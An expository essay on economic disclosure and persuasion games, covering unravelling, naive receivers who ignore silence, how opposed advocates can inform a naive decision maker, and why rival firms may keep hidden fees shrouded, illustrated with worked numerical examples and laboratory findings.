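# Competing advocates as a remedy for naive inference in disclosure

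## Disclosure, silence and the naive decision maker

A disclosure game models an informed party choosing what evidence to show someone who must then make a decision. The informed party, called the sender or advocate, wants a particular decision. The receiver wants the decision that fits the facts, but she knows only what the sender shows her and what she can work out for herself. Economists also speak of persuasion games, which Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, defines as games in which one or more sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what they do. For example, the officers of a company present audited accounts to possible investors, or a furnace salesman shows a customer a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime than some competing models. Every figure on the chart may be accurate, but the customer still has reason to wonder about the models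 it leaves out.

In theory, a buyer assumes that anything a salesman leaves out is unfavorable, so he has to show her everything. In practice, many people consider only the evidence in front of them. One proposal for protecting them is to let an opponent speak as well, such as a rival salesman or the lawyer for the other side, because each party has a reason to prove what the other would rather hide.

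### The game

The right decision depends on a fact called the state, which the sender observes and the receiver does not. In disclosure, the sender may stay silent but cannot lie. Evidence that he can withhold but cannot forge is called verifiable, and audited statements and laboratory certificates come close to this. In cheap talk, by contrast, the sender can claim anything without penalty, and the receiver has to decide whether to believe him at all.

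Take a good whose quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it or stay silent. The buyer then rates the good and pays a price equal to her rating. The seller wants a high rating whatever the quality, while the buyer wants her rating to match the quality.

Let θ be the quality and *a* the rating. The seller's message is either θ or nothing, and his payoff rises with *a* and does not depend on θ. The buyer's payoff is highest at *a* = θ. If her loss grows with the square of her error, (*a* − θ)², her best rating is the average quality of all goods that would come with the same message. With no message to go on, that average is 3. Her full-information decision is the rating she would give if she knew the quality, which is θ.

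### Unravelling

Suppose the buyer begins by treating a silent seller's good as average, a 3. A seller with a 4 or a 5 loses by staying silent, so he proves his quality. The buyer foresees this and concludes that silence comes only from sellers with a 1, a 2 or a 3, whose average is 2. But if silence earns a rating of 2, the seller with a 3 does better to prove his quality. That leaves sellers with a 1 or a 2, whose average is 1.5, so the seller with a 2 proves his quality too. Only sellers with a 1 remain, so the buyer rates a silent seller's good at 1, and a seller with a 1 gets the same price whether he speaks or not.

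Economists call this chain of reasoning unravelling. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, trace it to work by Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom between 1978 and 1981. It works with any number of grades. If the buyer correctly rates silent sellers at their average quality, and their qualities differ, the best of them is above that average and gains by proving it, so the group breaks up. A silent group of only 3s would not last either, because sellers with 1s and 2s would join it.

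The argument requires that proof cost nothing, that the buyer know the seller has it, and that her rating scale be fine enough. If she can give only whole-number ratings and the silent group consists of 1s and 2s, she is indifferent between rating them 1 and rating them 2. If she chooses 2, the seller with a 2 has no reason to speak.

When these conditions hold, a sceptical receiver reaches her full-information decision in every state, even though her only informant would like her to pay 5 for everything. She is sceptical in that she reads silence as a sign that the withheld fact is unfavourable to the silent party. This requires her to reason about messages she did not receive. She has to work out what a seller with a 4 would have done, and then what a seller with a 2 would have done once sellers with a 4 had disclosed. The sellers also have to expect her to reason this way.

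### The naive buyer

A naive receiver responds correctly to whatever the sender proves but infers nothing from silence. For example, she rates a good at 2 when the seller proves its quality is 2, but stays with the average of 3 when he discloses nothing, as if his silence were unrelated to quality.

The seller does best to prove a 4 or a 5 and hide a 1 or a 2. With a 3, he gets a rating of 3 either way. The buyer overrates the hidden 1s by two points and the hidden 2s by one, an average of 1.5. The unravelling stops at its first step because she never revises what she infers from silence once the 4s and 5s are disclosed, so a seller with a 3 or a 2 never comes under pressure to disclose.

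The naive buyer would do better if she never saw any evidence. She would then pay 3 for every good, which is often the wrong price but is right on average. Instead, she pays 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5 for the five qualities, an average of 3.6 for goods worth 3 on average, because the seller chooses when she sees evidence.

The temptation to stay silent can be large. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory version of the game with secret numbers in place of goods, in which the sender earns 110 − 20(5 − *a*)^1.4 points when the receiver guesses *a*. A sender whose number is 1 earns about 57 points if he stays silent and the receiver guesses 3, but loses about 29 if she guesses 1.

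Sceptical buyers protect naive ones only when there are enough of them. Suppose a seller cares about his average rating and three in five buyers are naive. If sellers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, naive buyers rate their goods at 3, while sceptics, who understand what the sellers are doing, rate them at 1.5. The average is 2.4, so a seller with a 2 does better by staying silent. Sceptics lose too, because they rate the silent goods correctly on average but cannot tell a 1 from a 2. If fewer than one in three buyers is naive, the average rating of this silent group falls below 2, and the seller with a 2 proves his quality. Sellers with a 1 still stay silent, and the remaining naive buyers still rate their goods at 3.

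### Neglecting silence and misweighing evidence

The naive buyer's only fault is that she neglects what silence means. Misweighing is a different fault, that of giving the wrong weight to evidence or arguments that somebody did present. A buyer misweighs if she sees proof that a good is a 2 but rates it a 4 because the certificate looks impressive or the salesman is charming.

Both buyers overpay, and an observer who saw only the prices could not tell them apart, but they need different remedies. Showing the missing certificate to the buyer who neglects silence corrects her mistake, since by definition she acts correctly on proof. It does not help the buyer who misweighs evidence, and it may give her one more thing to misjudge.

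Neglect of silence is harder to distinguish from misweighing evidence when the silence is partial. Suppose a seller has fifty customer reviews and prints the best three. What he shows his buyer is true, but if she is too impressed, she has failed to account for the forty-seven reviews he left out rather than misweighed the three he printed. Showing her the rest would correct her mistake.

Laboratory receivers underreact to silence. When Farina and Leccese ran the 1-to-5 game for fifty rounds without feedback, senders revealed 95 per cent of their 5s, 29 per cent of their 2s and 6 per cent of their 1s. After silence, receivers guessed 2.25 on average, when the hidden numbers averaged 1.79. When they saw the number, their guesses were nearly exact, at 2.07 for a 2 and 3.00 for a 3. So the typical receiver is less naive than the buyer in the example, who would have guessed 3, but still guesses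 too high after silence. In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) asked receivers how often senders revealed each number. They judged this correctly for low numbers but underestimated it for middling and high ones, which would lead them to overestimate how many silent senders had good numbers.

The newest experiment lets us compare the two faults within one task. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, recruited 414 students. A sender saw the colour of an urn, which was equally likely to be red or yellow, and the letters on some balls from it. Red urns held 45 per cent As and 10 per cent Ds, and yellow urns the reverse. The sender could show balls but not alter them, and he earned more the more confident the receiver was that the urn was red. The receiver stated the chance that it was red on a scale from 0 to 100, and the experimenters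 compared her answer with the best possible answer given how senders actually behaved.

In some sessions the sender held one ball and could show one, or held three and could show three, so he had no choice among balls. Receivers who saw everything guessed 4.95 points too high with one ball and 3.34 points too low with three, though the second error is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the sender showed nothing, they guessed 9.89 points too high with one ball and 14.64 points too high with three. On this task, neglecting silence caused larger errors per decision than misweighing the evidence shown. But balls from an urn of known composition are about the easiest evidence to weigh, so we should not expect errors as small with testimony or argument.

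In other sessions the sender held ten or fifty balls but could still show only one or three. Senders then almost never stayed silent, and most of them showed their best balls. Receivers allowed for this, but not enough. After seeing a single A, they guessed 82 on average when it was the sender's only ball and 64 when he had picked it out of fifty. Their guesses after a full set of balls were 4.68 to 11.64 points too high, depending on the session, about as large as the errors after silence. Farina and colleagues explain both errors with one kind of naive receiver, who takes the balls she sees at face value and infers nothing from those she doesn't see.

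### Changing the receiver or adding an opponent

Lawmakers often respond to silence by requiring disclosure. This suits a case like a restaurant's hygiene grade, a single fact that everyone knows exists. It does much less when the sender has many facts and can show only a few. Senders with ten or fifty balls already showed at least 95 per cent of the number allowed, so requiring them to show the full number would have changed almost nothing. The gain looks modest even in the game with a single ball. When Farina and colleagues simulated compulsory disclosure there, the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess rose from 0.32 to 0.34 if receivers also became better at reading the evidence, and did not rise if they behaved as before. Part of the reason is that a minority of senders with yellow urns withheld favourable balls, apparently because they did not want to mislead,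 and compulsory disclosure would remove that useful hint.

If senders can still stay silent, one remedy is to make receivers less naive, which experience can do. Farina and Leccese report that in the experiments of Jin and colleagues, disclosure came close to complete when players got feedback after every round and took turns as sender and receiver, training that few furnace buyers get.

A lighter intervention did not make receivers more sceptical. Farina and Leccese gave each sender two numbers, so that receivers would often see one number next to a blank, and expected the blank to arouse suspicion. The senders expected the same and revealed 33 per cent of their 1s and 2s, up from 17 per cent with a single number. But the receivers became, if anything, more generous, guessing 2.58 for hidden numbers whose true average was still below 2.

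The other remedy leaves the receiver as she is and adds an opponent. Suppose that a rival also holds proof of the quality and gains when the buyer's rating falls. When the seller hides a 2, the rival proves it, and the naive buyer rates the good at 2. She is still naive about silence, but the rival's disclosure leaves her none to misread. Sheth found something similar after adding a second sender, although this sender had his own number and competed for the receiver's custom. Senders hid less and receivers earned more, but receivers' guesses about hidden numbers did not significantly improve. The central question in the study of competing advocates is when an opponent can substitute for scepticism in the receiver, and how closely his interests and evidence must match the seller's for him to do so.

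## The theorem: when opposed advocates inform a naive decision maker

Many people believe that if interested parties compete to influence a decision, the relevant facts will come out. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, this belief has motivated freedom of speech and of the press, rules on media ownership and the adversarial system of trial. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that when the parties supply verifiable information, the belief holds only under certain conditions.

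A sophisticated receiver who knows the parties' preferences and which variables matter may not need competition, because she can learn everything from a single party. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if she is trying to advance the parties' welfare. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in other settings she needs both competition and scepticism.

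### One claimant and a naive judge

Suppose a judge has to award damages for a harm that is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100. She wants the award to equal the harm. The claimant knows the harm and wants as much money as he can get. He can prove any true statement about the harm. For example, he can show repair bills that add up to 40, which proves that the harm is at least 40, without saying whether there were other bills. The judge is naive and awards the midpoint of the range that nobody has ruled out.

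If the true harm is 40 and the judge sees no evidence, she awards 50. If the claimant proves that the harm is at least 40, she awards 70, the midpoint of the remaining range from 40 to 100. He can't do better, since a weaker lower limit or any upper limit would bring the midpoint down. A claimant with harm *h* gets (*h* + 100)/2, which is (100 − *h*)/2 too much. This excess averages 25 over all harms.

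The judge's awards are no closer to the truth than if she had heard nothing. With no evidence she awards 50 every time and is off by 25 on average, too high as often as too low. With the claimant's evidence she is still off by 25 on average, but always in his favour.

A sceptical judge assumes that, of the possibilities a party has left open, the one worst for him is true. When a claimant shows bills for 40, she reasons that he would have shown bills for 50 if he had them, so she reads "at least 40" as "exactly 40" and awards 40. A claimant who expects this proves the highest lower limit he can, and the award is right every time.

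To apply this rule, she has to know what the party wants. If a witness proves only that the harm is between 30 and 60, she should award 30 if he works for the claimant and 60 if he works for the other side. She also has to know what he could have told her. She can't be suspicious of his silence about an insurance payment if it never occurs to her that the claimant was insured.

### Adding the respondent

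The respondent, who pays the award, now takes part. He also knows the harm and can prove true statements about it. Once the claimant has proved "at least 40", the respondent faces an award of 70. He proves "at most 40", which leaves 40 as the only possibility, and the judge awards 40. He would like a lower award, but no evidence for one exists.

With both parties present, a harm of *h* leads to an award of (*h* + *h*)/2 = *h*, so neither party gains on average. The respondent is no more honest than the claimant. If he alone informed the judge, he would prove only upper limits on the harm, and she would award *h*/2, which is 25 too little on average.

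The judge is still naive, and she would award 70 again if the respondent did not appear. She doesn't need to know which party wants a high award or how likely different harms are. She doesn't need the midpoint rule either. If she always awarded the top of the remaining range, the respondent would still bring her down to 40, and if she always awarded the bottom, the claimant would bring her up to 40. If she had never thought of insurance, the respondent would mention the payment. Milgrom and Roberts make the general point that competition can reduce or eliminate the receiver's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication.

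### The premises and the proof

The result rests on four premises.

- The advocates' interests are opposed: for every state and every wrong decision, at least one advocate prefers the full-information decision to that wrong one.
- Every advocate knows the state.
- Every advocate can prove the state at no cost, and nobody can forge evidence.
- The receiver acts correctly on what an advocate proves, so that once she has seen proof of the state she takes the full-information decision.

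The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there is an equilibrium, meaning that no advocate can do better by changing his own disclosures alone, in which the receiver makes a wrong decision in some state. Some advocate would prefer the full-information decision. He knows the state and can prove it at no cost, and the other advocates can't stop him because no genuine evidence contradicts his proof. If he proves it, the receiver will make that decision. He would therefore gain by changing what he disclosed, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. So in equilibrium the receiver never decides wrongly.

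The theorem depends only on how the decision maker responds to a complete proof, not on what she infers from silence, and a naive decision maker responds to a complete proof as well as anyone.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) gives a version of this argument for a receiver who chooses between two actions. Suppose a town council must decide whether to permit a quarry. The state θ is the quarry's net benefit to the town, and every value between −50 and 50 is equally likely. The council should permit the quarry if θ is above 0. The developer profits from the quarry, so he wants it whenever θ is above −40. A residents' group suffers from the noise and wants it only if θ is above 10. Either party may prove the exact value of θ, prove that it lies in some range, or disclose nothing.

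If θ is above 0, the developer and the council want the same decision. If the council were going to refuse, the developer would prove θ and get his permit. If θ is below 0, the residents and the council want the same decision, and the residents would prove θ to stop a permit. The council therefore decides correctly in every equilibrium. This holds even if the advocates randomise over what they disclose, because each state has only one wrong decision, and one party always gains by removing any chance of it.

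If the developer is the only advocate, mistakes can occur only when he and the council disagree, which is when θ is between −40 and 0. A naive council errs in every such case, which is 40 per cent of the time. When θ is −5, for example, the developer proves that it is at least −5. The council takes the average of the remaining range, 22.5, and permits the quarry.

Parties with opposed interests, in the sense of the first premise, can still often agree. Both parties want the quarry if θ is 20, and neither wants it if θ is −45. The strength of the residents' bias also does not matter. A group that opposed every quarry would serve the council just as well, because the developer would prove his case whenever θ was positive.

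With more than two possible decisions, the simple proof applies when the advocates' disclosures lead to one definite decision. If the advocates randomised, the award might sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. A party who cared only about the average award might then have no reason to replace this gamble with the correct award. This problem does not arise in the damages example because each party has one best disclosure whatever the other does.

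### How the result depends on its premises

The parties' interests can differ without being opposed enough to lead the judge to the correct award. This happens if the claimant's business partner takes the respondent's place. He wants the award to be as close as possible to 60, which is enough to reopen their workshop without ruining the respondent, their best customer. The harm is again 40, and the claimant proves that it is at least 40. On that proof alone the judge would award 70, which the partner thinks is too much, but he prefers 60 to 40. So he proves that the harm is at most 80, and the judge awards the midpoint, 60.

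If the harm is 60 or more, the partner proves the exact upper limit and the award is correct. If it is below 20, the claimant's evidence brings the award to less than 60, and the partner does not challenge it. Averaged over all harms, the partner reduces the claimant's excess from 25 to 17. To correct every mistake, the judge needs somebody who would prefer the right award to each award that is too high, and the partner prefers it to only some of them. A rival firm may likewise fail to expose a hidden fee if it profits from the same customers' ignorance.

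Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the preferences that Milgrom and Roberts require as restrictive, and ask what competition does when preferences are arbitrary. In their model, the senders start with the same information as the receiver. Each chooses any experiment, at no cost, and the receiver sees all the results. Gentzkow and Kamenica find that adding senders or making their preferences less aligned never makes the set of equilibrium outcomes less informative, because a sender can add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it.

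This result is weaker than it sounds. Some outcomes are neither more nor less informative than others because they provide information about different questions, and the receiver may end up with information that is less useful to her. The result also offers little reassurance about naive receivers. In this model the receiver sees every experiment, so she never has to interpret a sender's silence. When Gentzkow and Kamenica let senders conceal their results instead, the outcomes stay the same, but only if the receiver draws the right conclusions from the concealment.

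The same model shows why it matters that the advocates know the state. Suppose the harm is either 0 or 100 with equal probability, neither party knows which, and a free test would reveal it. Without the test the judge awards 50. With the test she awards 0 or 100, which still averages 50. If the parties care only about the average award, neither has a reason to order the test, and the judge is wrong by 50 every time even though the parties' interests are opposed. If the claimant knew that the harm was 100, he would prove it.

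Suppose instead that the judge must award everything or nothing, and decides for the claimant when the odds are even. Without the test the respondent is certain to lose, so he orders it and wins half the time. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that complete opposition between the parties leads to full revelation when their payoffs are suitably nonlinear in the decision maker's beliefs, as they are here. When the advocates already know the facts, full revelation doesn't require this condition.

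The third premise is that the advocates can prove the state at no cost. If the judge would otherwise award 70 for a harm of 40, the respondent will pay up to 30 to prove the harm. If nobody can prove anything and talk is free, an opponent may make no difference. Sanesi and Vaccari point out that the receiver may then listen to one party and ignore the other. The party she ignores has no reason to say anything informative, which makes it reasonable to ignore him. Advocates who can distort the facts at a cost fall between this case and the theorem.

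The fourth premise is logically the least demanding, but it rules out misweighing the evidence. Suppose the judge sees conclusive proof that the harm is 40 but distrusts large companies, so she awards 55 whenever a company offers the proof. The respondent still prefers 55 to 70 and discloses everything, but the award is still wrong. The opposition of interests can't correct it because the respondent has nothing left to disclose.

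### A receiver who wants what is best for the parties

Milgrom and Roberts's second condition is that the receiver wants the decision that brings the parties the greatest total benefit. Any other decision gives them a smaller total, so at least one party is worse off than under the best decision and has a reason to prove the facts. So the first premise follows, even if the parties agree about most things.

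For example, an arbitrator must choose where two farms will dig a shared well. A northern site is worth 6 to each farm. An eastern site is worth 9 to the first farm and 2 to the second, and a southern site is worth 1 to each. The northern site is best, with a total of 12. The second farmer will show the arbitrator the survey if she is about to choose the eastern site, and either farmer will show it to her if she is about to choose the southern one.

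The theorem requires that everyone whose welfare the decision maker counts be able to take part. Suppose there is also a western site, worth 7 to each farm, which would lower the water table and leave a neighbour worse off by 4. Its total is 10, so the northern site is still best, assuming it does the neighbour no harm. But both farmers prefer the western site, and if the neighbour is absent, neither will mention the water table.

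A receiver who pursues her own interest benefits from this condition only if she has opposed advocates, and even then the decision that is right for her may reduce the total benefit to everyone. Sanesi and Vaccari show when this happens. In the quarry example, suppose that a permit is worth θ to the town, θ + 40 to the developer and θ − 10 to the residents' group. When θ is −5, the town loses 5, the residents lose 15 and the developer gains 35, for a net benefit of 15. A naive council informed only by the developer permits the quarry. If the residents' group proves that θ is −5, the council refuses. The better information leaves the town better off but the three parties together worse off.

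### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem guarantees the right decision, but some facts may never come out. If θ is 20, the developer only has to prove that the quarry would do the town more good than harm. The council then permits it without learning whether the benefit is 2 or 50, which would make it harder to set a fee for the permit later. In the damages example, the judge does learn the exact harm, because each level of harm requires a different award. But if a faulty heater caused the harm, she can reach the correct award without either party mentioning that thousands of other households own the same model.

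A second advocate with the same bias does not ensure a correct decision. If another claimant also wants the highest possible award, he too proves that the harm is at least 40, and the judge still awards 70. There is also an equilibrium in which both claimants prove that the harm is exactly 40, since neither can undo the other's proof by withholding his own. This equilibrium is fragile because neither claimant ever gains by proving an upper limit, and each loses by doing so if the other has not. The theorem is valuable because it rules out wrong decisions in every equilibrium, which requires an advocate who gains by correcting the judge.

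There is an exception when the receiver is unsure whether the senders have any information. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, Bhattacharya and Mukherjee found that she may then do best with senders who share the same extreme preference.

Ordinary business rivals may compete as fiercely as the claimant and the respondent do, but they are not opposed advocates if neither can prove the fact that the other is hiding. Suppose two sellers offer goods of quality 1 to 5 at the same price, and each can prove only the quality of his own. A naive buyer assumes that a silent seller's good is a 3, buys the good with the higher rating and tosses a coin if the ratings are equal. One seller has a 2 and the other a 1. If the seller with the 2 proves it, the buyer chooses his rival's good, which she still assumes is a 3. So both stay silent, and half the time she buys the worse good. If each seller could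 prove the other's quality as well, the buyer would learn both.

Rivalry of this kind still helps the buyer somewhat. If each of the five qualities is equally likely for each seller, a naive buyer who sees no evidence picks the worse good 40 per cent of the time. When sellers can prove their own quality, those with a 4 or a 5 do so, and she picks the worse good only 12 per cent of the time. But she continues to overrate any good whose seller hides a quality of 1 or 2.

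Rivals who hold separate facts may also help a sceptical buyer who doesn't know what to ask. Suppose she is choosing between two cars and has never thought about braking distance. Her scepticism doesn't help, because she can't hold a seller's silence against him on a subject she doesn't know exists. If one seller proves that his car stops quickly, she learns that braking distance matters and that sellers can prove it, so she becomes suspicious of the other seller's silence. A naive buyer would learn only about the first car. In this example the buyer needs both competition and scepticism, the combination that Milgrom and Roberts found necessary outside their two special conditions.

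### How little proof is enough

The theorem assumes that every advocate can prove the state completely. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, asked how much less provability would be enough. In their games, several informed parties speak in turn and can prove only some of what they claim, while the decision maker may know very little about their preferences or strategies. They gave necessary and sufficient conditions for her to have a rule of inference that always leads her to the truth. They found that surprisingly little provability is enough if she knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict.

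A variation on the damages example shows how this is possible. Suppose neither party can prove the harm, but each can disprove any false figure the other puts forward. The judge knows that one party wants a high award and the other a low one, but not which is which. She asks the first speaker for a figure and accepts it unless the second speaker disproves it. If he does, she awards whatever he asks for, except the figure he has just disproved.

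Suppose the harm is 40 and the claimant speaks first. If he says 70, the respondent disproves it and asks for an award of 0. If he says 30, the respondent does the same. If he says 40, the respondent can't disprove it, and the judge awards 40. This is the best the claimant can do, so he tells the truth. If the respondent speaks first, he also does best to say 40, because the claimant would disprove any lower figure and ask for 100. In both cases the judge reaches the right answer, even though nobody has proved it and the judge hasn't learned what either party wanted.

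The example depends on the claimant wanting more money whatever the harm and the respondent wanting to pay less. Lipman and Seppi studied parties like these, whose payoffs depend on the decision but not on the facts, in an earlier paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*. Their examples were advertising, political debates, lobbying, trials and contests for the control of companies.

The judge needs less proof here, but she has to draw a conclusion from silence. When the claimant says 40 and the respondent doesn't disprove it, she has to treat the figure as true. A naive judge acts only on what somebody proves, so she would ignore both the claim and the respondent's failure to answer it, and award 50. A court could instruct her to follow the rule, so she wouldn't have to work out why it is sound, but she would still have to be willing to decide a case on a claim that nobody had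 proved.

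## Hidden fees: why rival firms may not educate customers

Hotel guests compare room rates and often forget to ask about the price of parking. Competing hotels know about the parking charge and could advertise it at little cost, so we might expect one of them to. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, quote a similar argument from Shapiro (1995). A manufacturer could charge more for its machines and less for the supplies they use, tell buyers that its total price was lower, and win customers from its rivals.

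Gabaix and Laibson found that firms often have no reason to educate customers about hidden fees. The theorem about opposed advocates requires a firm that gains when the customer learns the truth, and there may not be one.

### The hotel and its rival

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, each firm sells a base good, such as a hotel room, a printer or a bank account, and an add-on that the customer may want later, such as parking, ink or an overdraft. The firm sets both prices and can advertise the add-on's price at no cost. Choosing to hide that price instead is called shrouding.

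A naive customer, whom Gabaix and Laibson call myopic, compares the prices of base goods and doesn't think about the add-on unless a firm points it out. A sceptical customer, whom they call sophisticated, assumes a hidden price is high and can plan ahead to avoid it. Naive customers seem to be common. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3 per cent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer, although ink costs ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life.

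Suppose that a room costs a hotel $100 to supply, that a naive guest, who hasn't planned ahead, spends $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, and that these extras cost the hotel nothing. If all guests are naive, competition brings the price of a room down to $80, and the hotel breaks even because each guest pays $100 in total. A guest who knew about the extras could avoid them by taking taxis, bringing her own phone and eating elsewhere, which would cost her $10 in money and trouble.

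A rival now offers rooms at $100 with free extras, and its advertisements warn travellers about charges at the first hotel. A guest who sees the warning can pay the rival $100, or she can pay $80 at the first hotel and avoid the charges at an inconvenience worth $10, for a total of $90. She therefore stays at the first hotel, which now loses $20 on her, and the rival gains nothing. To attract her, the rival would have to sell the room and the extras for less than $90, losing more than $10 on every guest.

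Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Education makes a customer better off but less profitable, so no firm wants to provide it. This holds even though advertising is free in this example, and it holds whether the warning reaches every guest or only a few.

Three of the theorem's four premises hold here. The rival knows about the charges, it can prove them at no cost, and the guest acts correctly once she sees the proof. The fourth premise, that the firms' interests are opposed, fails. The guest mistakenly stays at the first hotel and buys the extras, whereas with full information she would stay there and avoid them. The first hotel is $20 better off if she makes the mistake. The rival makes no sale in either case, so it has no reason to correct her, and if it hides charges of its own, it would rather she didn't learn to look for them.

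### How many naive customers are needed

In the example, every guest was naive. Suppose instead that a share α are naive and the rest are sceptical. Sceptical guests avoid the extras, so the average guest spends only 20α dollars on them, and competition brings the price of a room to 100 − 20α. Including the $10 inconvenience of avoiding the extras, a sceptical guest's total cost is 110 − 20α. She prefers this to an honest hotel at $100 if α is more than one half. An educated guest faces the same choice, so a rival can't win customers by educating them when more than half of guests are naive.

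In general, an equilibrium with shrouding exists if

α > *e*/*p*,

where *e* is the customer's cost of avoiding the add-on and *p* is the most a firm can charge for it before customers complain or leave. Here *e*/*p* is 10/20. If the naive share is below this level, there is an equilibrium in which hotels advertise their extras. They charge $90 for the room and $10 for the extras, and every guest buys both because avoiding the extras would save her nothing.

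Shrouding needs fewer naive customers when the add-on is easier to avoid. If guests could avoid the $20 of extras with $2 of trouble, one naive guest in ten would be enough. An honest hotel would find it even harder to attract an educated guest, because she could get the cheap room with hardly any inconvenience.

When firms hide their charges, naive customers partly subsidise sceptical ones. If three guests in four are naive, a hotel room costs $85. A naive guest pays $105 in total, including extras. A sceptical guest pays $85 and spends $10 worth of effort avoiding the extras, so her total is $95, which is $5 less than she would pay if all prices were open. The hotel would rather not serve her, but raising the room price would also drive away the naive guests who buy the extras. Her effort is also wasteful, because the services she avoids cost the hotel nothing to provide.

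Customers can also learn from experience. Suppose each guest faces the charge four times, and a naive guest pays it three times before she starts to avoid it. In Gabaix and Laibson's extended model, shrouding then requires a naive share of two thirds instead of one half. But they doubt that learning will end hidden charges, because new customers arrive, old ones forget and firms invent new fees.

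### Fees that customers cannot avoid

The curse of debiasing arises because an educated guest can keep the cheap room and avoid the extras. If the hotel makes everyone pay the $20, learning about the fee no longer gets her this bargain. Competition may still protect guests. If it forces the hotel to lower its room price to $80, each guest pays $100 in total, which is what the room costs to supply. The hidden fee then harms only guests who would have stayed at home if they had known the full price.

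*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies what happens when the visible price can't fall far enough to offset the hidden fee. US law, for example, prevents investment funds from offering discounts to new investors at the expense of existing ones, so the entry charge can't be negative. A credit card company that paid people to take its card would attract people who took the money and never used the card.

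In their model, every buyer has to pay a visible price and a hidden one. Any firm can reveal the hidden prices of all firms to all customers at no cost. If nobody does, firms charge the highest hidden price and the lowest visible price they can. A firm has no reason to reveal the hidden prices if

*s*(*f* + *a* − *c*) ≥ *v* − *u* − *c*.

Here *f* is the floor on the visible price, *a* is the highest possible hidden price, *c* is the firm's cost, and *s* is its share of customers. The product is worth *v* to a customer, and *u* is what she gets by doing without it, so *v* − *u* is the most she would knowingly pay. The left side of the inequality is what the firm earns, per customer in the market, by keeping quiet about the hidden prices. The right side is the most it could earn by revealing them and selling to everyone. Shrouding is an equilibrium if the inequality holds for every firm.

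For example, suppose a credit card costs a bank 20 a year to provide. The visible fee can't go below 0, and the hidden charges can reach 80. Each bank therefore earns 60 a year on every card it issues. The card is worth 45 to a customer, who takes it because she thinks it is free.

If two banks share the market equally, each earns 30 per customer in the market. If one of them reveals the charges, customers will no longer pay 80 for a card that is worth 45 to them. The bank can then sell the card to all of them at an open price of 45, but it earns only 25 per customer, so both banks keep quiet. With three banks, each earns only 20 by keeping quiet, so any of them would earn more by revealing the charges. Once the charges are revealed, competition brings the full price down to 20.

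If the card is worth only 15 to a customer, it is wasteful, because it costs the bank 20 to provide. A bank that revealed the charges could get at most 15 for it. An educated customer would do without the card, and no bank gains from that, so even a bank with 1 per cent of the customers does better to keep quiet. This is the second way the opposition of interests can fail. The educated customer leaves the market, whereas in the hotel example she stays with the firm that deceived her.

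Customers who already know about the hidden charges can lead a firm to reveal them only if the product is worth more than it costs to provide. Suppose a quarter of the two banks' customers know. They refuse to pay 80 for a card worth 45, so each bank earns 22.5 by keeping quiet but would still earn 25 by revealing the charges to everyone. One of the banks will therefore reveal them. If the card is worth only 15, informed customers never buy it at a price that covers its cost, so their presence changes nothing. Heidhues and colleagues infer that an industry that has attracted many firms and still hides its charges is probably selling a wasteful product.

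Inventing a better product can make matters worse. Suppose that all banks can also provide a debit card, which costs them 10 and is worth 40 to a customer. Customers can see its price, so competition brings the price down to 10, and the card leaves a customer 30 better off. The credit card would leave her at most 25 better off at a price that covered its cost. But a naive customer chooses the credit card because she thinks it is free and will leave her 45 better off.

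When customers can use a debit card, none of the three banks reveals the hidden charges, though one would have if there were no debit card. This is because educated customers would switch to the debit card, on which the banks make no profit. To keep them on the credit card, a bank would have to charge no more than 15, which is below its cost. The credit card is now wasteful compared with the debit card, and the customers who know enough to switch put no pressure on the banks to be honest with the rest.

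Firms do have a reason to reveal an extra service that is worth at least its price to customers. Heidhues and colleagues show that if customers overlook such a service, shrouding can't last, because a firm that tells them about it can undercut its rivals without putting customers off the product.

### Competing for customers who underread silence

A firm may also hide the quality of its product, as sellers do in a disclosure game. In *Cursed Consumers and the Effectiveness of Consumer Protection Policies*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) examined two sellers who choose both their prices and what to disclose. Each seller's product is either good, and worth 1 to a customer, or worthless. Both sellers know the quality of both products, but each can prove only the quality of his own.

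If both products are good or both are worthless, competition brings the price to zero and nobody overpays. Suppose instead that each product has a 60 per cent chance of being good, and only one turns out to be. The seller of the good product proves its quality and his rival stays silent. Sceptical customers infer from the silence that the rival's product is worthless, but naive ones assume it is average and value it at 0.6.

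If the good seller charges 1, the only customers he can be sure of are the sceptical ones. To be sure of the naive ones as well, he has to charge 0.4, because they think they would gain 0.6 from the other product if its seller gave it away. If 70 per cent of customers are naive, a price of 1 would bring in 0.3 per customer in the market, so he prefers to charge 0.4, and all customers buy the good product at that low price.

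If only 20 per cent of customers are naive, the good seller earns 0.8 by charging 1, so he has little reason to cut his price to 0.4. In equilibrium both sellers vary their prices unpredictably. The good seller charges between 0.8 and 1, with an average of 0.96, and the seller of the worthless product charges between 0.4 and 0.6. Naive customers buy the worthless product 82 per cent of the time.

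So naive customers are at greater risk when there are few of them, the reverse of what Gabaix and Laibson found for hidden fees. A campaign that educated most but not all of them could do harm. If it reduced the share of naive customers from 70 to 20 per cent, the price of the good product would more than double, and many of the remaining naive customers would buy something worthless. If it educated everyone, they would all buy the good product, but its seller would charge them the full 1.

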